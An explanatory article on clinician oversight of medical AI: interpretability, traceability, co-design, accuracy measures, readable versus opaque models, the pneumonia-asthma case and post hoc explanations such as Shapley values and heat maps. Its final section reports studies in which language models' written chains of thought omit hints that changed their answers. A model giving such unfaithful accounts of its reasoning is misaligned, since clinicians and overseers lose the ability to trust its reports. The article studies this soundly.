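# Clinician oversight of medical AI: interpretability, traceability and keeping final decisions with professionals

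## What medical AI does and what clinicians are asked to check

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that applies patterns found in past data to patient care, for example to estimate a risk, read an image, draft a note or suggest a diagnosis. Much of it is clinical decision support, which gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. A clinician decides what to do with the software's output.

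Many people in medicine and health policy believe this arrangement is safe only if it meets four conditions. Clinicians must be able to understand the system (interpretability). Someone must be able to work out from records how an output was produced, who saw it and what they did with it (traceability). The clinicians who will use the system and the patients affected by it must help decide what it does and how it fits into care (co-design). And a professional must make the final decision. Evidence can support the need for one of these conditions while weakening the case for another.

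### Four kinds of system

A risk score is a number or grade that software computes from a patient's health record. *Machine Learning for Clinical Decision-Making* (Sanchez-Martinez, Camara and colleagues, 2022) describes models that use electronic records to separate low-risk from high-risk heart patients. The models grade findings as non-urgent, urgent or critical so that an emergency department can direct its limited resources. A clinician sees one grade, which can change the order in which doctors see patients.

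Image-reading AI labels what is in a scan, photograph or microscope slide. Gitau's *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) examines software that picks out plasma cells, a type of white blood cell, in digitised bone marrow smears. Too many plasma cells point to the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Gitau's example comes from doctoral research, but related products are on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) describes Paige Prostate Detect as the first AI software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to help pathologists read digitised prostate biopsy slides.

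A language model generates text in response to text. A doctor may ask one to summarise the research on a treatment or draft a reply to a message a patient sent through the hospital's online portal. The output is prose, so there is no single number to compare with a known answer, and a fluent draft can contain a false statement anywhere.

An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes several steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. MedTech Dive reports on UpDoc, a company that uses agentic AI to follow up patients between visits. An agent doing this kind of work might ask a patient about symptoms, compare the answers with the record, and alert a nurse or book an appointment. If it misunderstands the first answer, the mistake affects every later step, and a clinician who reviews only the booking will probably not notice.

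The more of the reasoning software takes over, the more harm a mistake can do. In cardiology, Sanchez-Martinez and colleagues see much higher risk in software that interprets a patient's condition or recommends an action than in software that only acquires images or takes measurements. The FDA is considering a similar approach for devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. In an August 2026 discussion paper, which National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises, the agency requested comment on a possible scheme that would rate these devices by clinical significance and by how autonomously they act. The paper sets no policy.

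### How widely doctors use them

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States, last updated on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*). IntuitionLabs, an advisory firm for the life-science industry, counted 1,614 entries in that version, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a consistent round figure. The list has grown quickly, with 226 entries dating from 2023 and 335 from 2025, by IntuitionLabs' count.

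Most AI medical devices authorized by the FDA read images. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) announces a study, led by the company's founder, which found that the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of 1,430 records up to December 2025. The pathology panel had reviewed nine. The lead author suggests that radiology leads because it already had digital images, common file standards and systems for moving scans, which gave developers somewhere to deploy their software, but the study did not test that explanation.

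FDA staff compile the list in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, and the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. An entry shows that a company may sell the device, but not how many hospitals use it.

The best recent figures on physicians' use of AI come from the American Medical Association (AMA), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question on use named at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release (2026) gives 81% as the share of physicians who use AI, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the better figure. The 72% is self-reported, and the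 AMA changed its answer options between surveys, which makes the trend less clear.

The physicians' most common use of AI was summarizing research and standards of care, reported by 39%, three times the 2024 share. Another 30% had AI write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% had it draft replies to patients' portal messages. Only 17% reported using it to assist diagnosis.

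The two sets of figures describe largely different software, since the FDA's list consists mostly of image readers and the surveyed physicians mostly report using tools that handle text. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service. US law also excludes much software from the definition of a device, including tools for administrative support and some clinical decision support. The Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI. The vetting then falls to hospitals, and people at large hospital systems have told Cohen that vetting one complex algorithm properly can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Many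 hospitals cannot afford that, and without proper vetting, the clinician using the tool may be the only real check.

### From a bone marrow sample to a diagnosis

Gitau's plasma cells illustrate what such a check would involve. Long before any particular patient arrives, the maker collects images of marrow cells, has experts label them, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The maker also states the system's intended use, which covers its purpose, patients, users and setting. If the software counts as a medical device, a regulator reviews the maker's evidence against that intended use. A hospital then buys the system, connects it to its own slide scanner and records, and decides which staff will see the results.

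When a patient has suspected myeloma, a doctor draws marrow, and a laboratory smears it on a slide and scans it. For each cell in the scan, the model computes a probability for every cell type, but the software normally keeps only the most probable one. Gitau gives the example of a borderline cell with a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor B-cell. The screen shows only "plasma cell", which hides the near-tie. The software then adds up its labels and reports the percentage of plasma cells. A haematologist, a specialist in blood disease, considers that percentage alongside the slide and the patient's other results. The World Health Organization (WHO) criteria of 2022 require at least 10% clonal plasma cells (cells descended from a single abnormal one) for a myeloma diagnosis, so the percentage can affect whether the patient has demanding chemotherapy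 or goes home.

An error can enter at any point along this path. Experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells, so a model trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's habits. The hospital's scanner may differ from the one the manufacturer used. Cohen adds that the same system can give very different results in different hospitals, depending on staffing, training and the experience of the users. The haematologist is responsible for the decision, but being asked to "check the output" could mean checking the label, the probability behind it, the scan or the training data, and most screens show only the label.

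### Four measures of accuracy

Makers and researchers use a few standard measures to report how well a system performs. Suppose a smear has 1,000 cells, of which 100 are plasma cells. The software flags 180 cells as plasma cells, 90 of them correctly.

| Measure | What it tells a clinician | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the real cases, how many the software finds | It finds 90 of the 100 plasma cells: 90% |
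| Specificity | Of the non-cases, how many it correctly leaves alone | It leaves alone 810 of the 900 other cells: 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the cases it flags, how many are real | 90 of its 180 flags are right: 50% |
| Calibration | Whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right | Of the labels it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct |

If 100 of the 1,000 cells in a smear are plasma cells, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 other cells, so half its flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises as the target gets rarer. In a second smear with only 20 plasma cells in 1,000, the same software finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980 cells. Its positive predictive value drops to about 16%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. It also reports 116 plasma cells,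 or 11.6%, which is above the 10% threshold for myeloma, when the patient's true figure is 2%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is an even worse guide. On that second smear, a program that called every cell "not a plasma cell" would be 98% accurate but find no plasma cells. Gitau warns about this, since plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of a smear at first assessment. A good average can also hide failures if a model does well on typical plasma cells but misses the abnormal variants that are most common in aggressive disease, where the right answer matters most for treatment.

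Good calibration helps clinicians judge when to look harder. Most image readers use modern neural networks, which tend to be overconfident, and a doctor cannot detect this from a single output. All four measures also need a correct answer to compare with. Where experts disagree about the cells, a score of 94% means 94% agreement with whoever labelled them.

### One argument behind four demands

The four safeguards can all be justified by the clinician's responsibility for acting on an AI output. Clinicians must answer for the result to the patient and possibly to a court. It is unfair to hold them responsible for a decision they couldn't control, so they need certain powers over the output. They must be able to question it, which requires interpretability, and to reconstruct it later if the patient is harmed and memories differ, which requires traceability. They must also be able to use the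 system in the time and setting they work in, which its designers are unlikely to get right without clinicians' help. Finally, they must be able to override the output, meaning act against it, because otherwise their "final decision" would only be approval of someone else's.

On this argument, each safeguard supports the others. A haematologist who may reject the plasma cell count but cannot find out where it came from can only guess when to reject it. A good explanation is of little use if reading it takes longer than counting the cells by hand. Gitau's own proposals also combine the safeguards: showing confidence levels next to outputs, requiring clinicians to document that they confirm a recommendation, making disagreement easy in the interface, and auditing the errors.

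One objection is that the argument covers what a clinician needs to answer for a decision, without showing that a clinician who has all of it will catch the software's mistakes. People tend to accept automated output with too little checking, which is called automation bias. A more basic objection is that the argument is about who can answer for a decision, while patients mostly want the decision to be right. If an uninterpretable system produced better outcomes for patients than an interpretable one, a defender of the four safeguards would have to explain why accountability justifies the worse outcomes. Resolving this requires experiments as much as ethical argument.

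### Where the demands were set down

The best-known statement is the WHO's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health, which WHO (2021) announced on 28 June 2021. Its six principles are to protect human autonomy, serve people's safety and the wider public good, make AI's workings open and explainable to those who rely on it, make somebody accountable for its results, treat all groups fairly, and keep AI responsive and sustainable over time. ITU (2022), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, later endorsed these principles in a non-binding document of its own. The demand that humans make the final decision comes from the autonomy principle. Diplomatic Courier's *WHO Issues Guidelines for Ethical AI in Health Sector* reports that designers should ultimately leave medical decisions to humans. In practice this can include deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision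 and varying the amount of human discretion, which is looser than requiring a doctor to approve every output.

FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline that Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, is more of a checklist for developers. *Current AI technologies in cancer diagnostics and treatment* reports that 117 experts from 50 countries produced it, and that it sets out 30 best practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Some of the practices directly affect clinical staff. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, highlights the logging of both AI predictions and clinical decisions, periodic audits for declining performance, and training suited to the tool's users.

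Of the four demands, only explainability has a heading in both documents. Traceability has one only in FUTURE-AI, and human control only in the WHO's document. Neither has a heading for co-design, though both recommend something similar. FUTURE-AI recommends that developers define the intended use and user requirements, which *ESR Essentials* identifies as the first guiding principle under universality. The WHO's release, as reprinted by the Asian Development Bank (ADB), calls for governments, providers and designers to work together at every stage of designing, developing and deploying an AI technology. Physicians were more specific about their own involvement in the AMA survey, where 55% wanted to be consulted on decisions about AI in their practice and another 30% wanted responsibility for implementing it.

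## Models that clinicians can read in full

The most direct way to let clinicians question an output is to give them an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its full calculation from the patient's data to the result. The alternative is an opaque model, often called a black box, with a separate method that produces explanations afterwards. Whether hospitals should insist on interpretable models depends on how much accuracy they would lose, and on whether reading a model reveals mistakes that testing misses.

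### From points to a probability

Doctors already use points-based scores, which are interpretable models. Each score assigns a whole number of points to a few findings and converts the total into a risk. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that physicians have developed hundreds of these scores.

The score below, invented for illustration, estimates an 82-year-old woman's risk of dying from pneumonia. She is breathing 34 times a minute, has low blood pressure and does not have cancer.

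| Finding | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 2 | 2 |
| More than 30 breaths a minute | 2 | 2 |
| Low blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Cancer | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

The next step is to convert five points into log-odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In this invented score, a patient with no points has log-odds of −3.5, and each point adds 0.5.

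$$\text{log-odds} = -3.5 + (0.5 \times 5) = -1.0$$

$$\text{probability} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.0}} \approx 0.27$$

Suppose a model gives a patient five points, which corresponds to a 27% risk of death. Her doctor can see that two of those points come from her breathing rate. If a nurse counted her breaths just after she had climbed the stairs, the doctor can remove the two points and recalculate the risk, which falls to 12%.

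Adding points on the log-odds scale keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 100%, however many points a patient has. It also means that the effect of a point on the risk depends on the patient's other findings. Cancer would raise this woman's risk from 27% to 50%, but would raise the risk of a patient with no other findings only from about 3% to 8%.

Software can choose which findings a score includes and how many points each one gets. Rudin describes methods that search for the model that minimizes the error rate on past cases plus a penalty for each term. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra term is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, which is one reason developers often don't attempt it.

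A score has sharp steps, so a patient of 79 gets no points for age and a patient of 80 gets two. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the steps with curves. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also allows for pairs of findings:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the probability of the outcome, such as death, and $g$ converts it to log-odds. The starting value $\beta_0$ is about −2.2 if one patient in ten dies. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one finding, such as age, that a clinician can view on a graph. Each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of findings whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a clinician can view it as a heat map.

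In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, age contributes about −0.25 to the log-odds of death for patients under 50, rising to about +0.35 at 85. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which more than doubles the odds of death. The software first fitted a curve for each variable, then searched for pairs of variables that explained what the curves had missed. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One combined age with cancer, because cancer added the most risk in the youngest patients. Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so an expert can delete one without changing the model's average prediction.

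### How asthma came to look protective

The history of the pneumonia model goes back to the mid-1990s, when a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each finding a single weight. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

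The project also tested a program that wrote its findings as if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma, without the care that had lowered their risk.

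The researchers could delete the rule that asthma was protective. They reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data, though Caruana and colleagues don't describe any test that confirmed this. The team knew several ways to fix how a network handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They worried about mistakes that no rule had revealed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective too. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also made the asthma mistake, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

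Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients from the same project, about 11% of whom had died. They trained their GAM on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the first project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had lower risks because they had received earlier and more aggressive care.

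Deleting the asthma graph is easy, but knowing what to replace it with is harder. The records mostly describe people with asthma who had intensive treatment, so they can't be used to estimate how many would have died without it. A clinician who redraws the graph has to get that number from other knowledge. The edited model would probably also look less accurate on the hospital's records, because the patients with asthma in those records did survive more often.

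### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterward. She says such an explanation can't fully match the model it describes, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. Her main argument is that complex models aren't necessarily more accurate, as many developers assume. When the data are structured, with columns that mean something to a person, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

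She adds that a readable model can end up more accurate, because people who understand its results can find and fix faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it much more.

Complexity also creates chances for human error. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain a mistake. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. In medicine, doctors often know something about a patient that isn't in the database. They can check whether a readable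 score already includes it, but with a black box they have to guess how far to adjust the result.

Rudin argues that companies keep selling complicated models, even where simple ones work well, because no one has found a good way to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests two possible mandates. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem.

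### What readable models cost in accuracy

Two medical studies allow a direct comparison on patient records. In one, Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the other, *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained short formulas to pick out patients with three kinds of high blood pressure, so that doctors could screen them for a treatable hormonal cause. Their measure, the AUPRC, summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, and higher is better.

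| Task | Measure | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.8576 | 0.8493 (boosted trees) |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC | 0.7833 | 0.7835 (boosted trees) |
| High blood pressure | AUPRC | 0.99 | 1.00 (random forest) |
| High blood pressure with unexplained low potassium | AUPRC | 0.96 | 0.96 (random forest) |
| High blood pressure that resists treatment | AUPRC | 0.78 | 0.90 (random forest) |

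The opaque models here combine many decision trees. On four of the five tasks, they were barely better than the readable model or slightly worse. On the fifth and most complex task, the readable formula did much worse than the opaque models, although the test had only 300 patients and the margins of error just overlap. The formula had 11 parts, and the random forest had 119,760.

The pneumonia comparison leaves out the original neural networks. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, states that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. Those networks are now a weak standard, so more recent comparisons matter more.

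*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) includes results for nine clinical classification datasets. On six, logistic regression beat or came within 0.012 of two strong opaque methods, CatBoost (boosted trees) and TabPFN (a neural network pretrained to handle tables). On the other three, it trailed the better of the two by 0.046 to 0.13. The largest gap was on kidney data, where logistic regression scored 0.688 and TabPFN 0.818. Logistic regression can only fit straight-line relationships, so a GAM might have closed some of that gap.

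Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that readable models lose only a little accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat the standard readable models on nearly all the general datasets its developers tried, so those models had not extracted everything useful from the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. A boosted form of GAM was among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories, which is what most diagnosis requires. A developer who gives up after trying one readable method may therefore have picked the wrong one.

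Rudin is right that interpretable models built on tables of patient data need not be less accurate, but on some problems they are. Nobody can tell which problems those are without building both an interpretable model and a black box, which is a good argument for her weaker mandate.

Her claim is much less secure for images and free text. A GAM adds up the effects of single findings and a few pairs, which works when each column, such as age, means something by itself. A tumour is a pattern across thousands of pixels that can appear in different parts of a scan, so a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that GAMs compete well on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together. Deep networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation,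 generally do best where data are plentiful.

Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She argues that developers can still build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy, for instance by making the network compare a new image with earlier cases. These comparisons give a doctor something useful to examine, but no one can follow the network's full calculation, so it meets a weaker standard than a points score does. Most of the imaging systems that Ennab and Mcheick (2024) review in *Enhancing interpretability and accuracy of AI models in healthcare* are opaque deep networks that don't meet even this weaker standard. The fact that developers chose to build opaque systems doesn't prove that they had no alternative.

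Text has a similar problem. La Cava and colleagues' formula for resistant high blood pressure uses doctors' notes only to check whether they mention hypertension more than 40 times. This count is easy to read but discards nearly everything the doctor wrote. Most AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list analyze images, and physicians mostly report using AI for text, so fully readable models are strongest in an area that makes up a minority of the medical AI now in use.

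Even with tabular data, a model that someone could read in principle may be too long to read in practice. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues show the few terms that contribute most to each patient's prediction. This helps with individual patients, but nobody is likely to check all 4,000 graphs for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, also argues that the graphs for pairs of findings are often so irregular that practitioners can't compare them with what they know. Koike restricted every pair to a simple smooth shape. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard GAM and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

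### London's defence of tested black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in 2019, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still give lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022), but they repeat both examples and concede that these are a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether.

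London also argues that medical theories are often wrong, and that a convincing explanation can keep a bad treatment in use. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed they were wrong. Doctors' own judgements are also often hard to inspect. London concludes that patients are safest when researchers test a system carefully and hospitals use it only for tasks on which it has proved reliable.

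On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is readable harms patients. If an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, a hospital that picks the readable one misses five more cancers in every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the risk.

London also rejects the usual lesson of the asthma case. The model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which is useful because it can identify patients who need more than standard care. The mistake was to use those predictions to decide who could safely stay at home. His remedy is to check what a dataset can support and to validate the system for the exact decision it will inform.

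This explains what went wrong, but not how anyone would have noticed. Researchers usually test a model on records they held back from training, and in those records people with asthma had also gone to intensive care, so a network that had learned the asthma pattern would have passed. A trial that used the network to send patients home might have exposed the problem, but it would have put those patients at risk. A doctor who asked how the hospital had treated people with asthma might also have spotted it, but it was the readable rule that prompted someone to ask.

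### When a tested model moves to another hospital

Another weakness of the analogy with aspirin is that an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model that is reliable in one hospital may not be in another, for example because staff there fill in records differently.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, make this argument against London with a well-known example. A model that separated photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves relied on snow in the background. It was highly accurate but would have failed on any wolf standing on grass. Rudin gives a medical example, a neural network that used the word "portable" printed on X-rays. The word describes the X-ray machine, so the network's accuracy could drop in a hospital with different equipment.

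Both examples support looking inside a model. But researchers found each fault in an opaque system, without needing a fully interpretable one, so the examples don't show that hospitals must do without opaque systems.

The pneumonia model provides better evidence. Its graph for heart rate has an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Staff had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal, and the database had stored it as zero. If a second hospital recorded the actual number, most of its patients would have heart rates missing from the model's training data, and the model would have no basis for its predictions about them. The original test would not have revealed this, because the test patients came from the same database. Anyone who looked at the graph could have found the problem before another hospital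 used the model.

Simpler models might also hold up better at new sites, though the evidence is thin. La Cava and colleagues trained models at 70% of their primary care sites and tested them at the rest. On the low-potassium task, the readable formula scored 0.92 and the random forest 0.88, but the margins of error overlap widely. Reading a model helps a hospital work out what to test, but it doesn't replace external validation, which means testing the model on patients from elsewhere.

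Hatherley and colleagues also argue that an accurate output helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it sensibly. Experts tend to reject algorithms that seem opaque to them, even when following the algorithm would give better results. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. This is possible, but Hatherley and colleagues don't cite a trial in which it happened. Doctors who find a model easy to understand might also trust it when they shouldn't.

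### Reading an association as a cause

A readable model shows the associations it found in past records, which may or may not be causal. Caruana and colleagues warn about this using their own age curve, which jumps at 67. Many patients retire at around 65, so a change in activity or health insurance might explain the jump. It might also come from another variable or from chance, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which. If the team added or removed a finding and retrained the model, some of the other curves would change shape.

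London worries that clear graphs will encourage people to treat associations as causes and act on them. Developers of readable models share some of this concern. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces a GAM built from simple rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, and that users shouldn't treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field validate them.

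A doctor could easily make this mistake with the formula for resistant high blood pressure, which raises a patient's score if their calcium has ever exceeded 10.1 mg/dL. The doctor might conclude that high calcium makes blood pressure harder to treat. But La Cava and colleagues found that patients with high calcium had spent more days on thiazide diuretics and beta-blockers, both used to treat high blood pressure. The high calcium probably reflected, at least in part, treatment the patients had already received, as survival had for the patients with asthma.

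## Explanations of opaque models and whether they help

Deep networks that analyze images and language models that generate text are far too large for anyone to follow in full. Developers therefore add post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an opaque model's output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterward. These explanations can misdescribe how the model reached its output. Even an accurate explanation may not help clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones, and only experiments with clinicians can show whether it does.

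### Sharing out a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. A popular version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. In a medical model, the players are inputs such as blood pressure, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average patient's.

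$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the share for input $i$, $N$ is the full set of $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when it has only the inputs in $S$. The square bracket measures how much the prediction changes when input $i$ is added to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

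Suppose an opaque model uses only breathing rate and blood pressure, and predicts these risks of death for one patient (the figures are invented):

| Inputs the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Breathing rate only | 18% |
| Blood pressure only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

Breathing rate adds 8 points if it arrives first and 16 if it arrives after blood pressure. Blood pressure adds 4 or 12.

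$$\phi_{\text{breathing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 16) = 12 \qquad \phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 12) = 8$$

The two shares add up to 20 points, the gap between this patient's 30% and the average of 10%. The calculation needs only four predictions for two inputs but more than a million for twenty, so software often estimates the shares from a sample.

$v(S)$ is awkward to calculate because most models can't run with an input missing. The software has to fill in a value, and how it does so can change the answer when inputs are correlated. For example, a model might receive a patient's blood oxygen from both a finger probe and a blood sample, but use only the probe reading. The two readings nearly always agree, so if the software fills in a missing probe reading from patients with a similar blood sample, the sample alone is enough to reproduce the prediction. Each reading then gets half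 the credit, although the model ignores the blood sample.

The software could instead borrow the missing reading from a random patient. The unused sample would then correctly get no credit. But if the model did use both readings, this method would give it pairs that no real patient has, and its predictions for those pairs mean little. Developers call both results Shapley values, and a bar chart of them doesn't show which method was used.

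An attribution share also describes the model, not the disease. If the 1990s pneumonia networks had learned that asthma was protective, a correct attribution would have shown asthma lowering the patient's predicted risk, and a doctor could have taken this as a reason to send the patient home.

### Heat maps over images

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most affected the output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, by far the most common method.

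Grad-CAM uses one of the last layers of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids. Each grid $A^k$ records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. For each value in a grid, the software calculates how much the score $y$ for a diagnosis, say pneumonia, would change if that value rose slightly. It averages the results over the grid's $Z$ cells to get the grid's weight, then multiplies each grid by its weight and adds them together.

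$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Finally, it sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid $L$ to the size of the image and colours it. In a common type of network the grid is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. The smooth colouring makes the map look much more precise than it is.

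A heat map shows where the network responded, but not what it responded to. A red patch low in the left lung could be a response to cloudy tissue, the edge of the heart or a tube. Because the method drops negative totals, the map also omits areas that counted against the diagnosis.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps describe the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning ought to change. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers randomized the higher layers. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any trained model. A clinician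 could easily mistake an outline of the ribs and heart on a chest X-ray for an explanation of the model's result.

A map can pass that test because it depends on the model, yet still describe the model badly. Saporta and colleagues (2022) used a harder test in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, comparing seven heat-map methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on conditions that were small or had complex shapes.

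This benchmark measures whether the map covers the disease, not whether it covers what the network used. If a network relies on the word "portable" printed on the film, a faithful map would highlight that word and score poorly. A low score could therefore result from a problem with the map or with the network. Either way, a clinician who used the colours to find a small lesion would often look in the wrong place.

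Explanations can also be more reliable for some groups than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) examined SAIS, an AI system that grades surgeons' technique. Its explanations for needle handling assessments scored about 0.54 on AUPRC for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

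### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces its answer, by generating likely text one fragment at a time. Developers can have it write out its reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards. Reasoning written first can influence the answer, because the model generates each fragment from the text so far, but it may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

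A model's written reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by rearranging a set of example questions so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their written reasons consistently left out the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), planting hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Neither experiment was about patient care, and both used models that companies have since replaced. But medical records contain many such hints. For example, a referral letter might include another doctor's guess, and a model could adopt that guess while citing only the blood tests.

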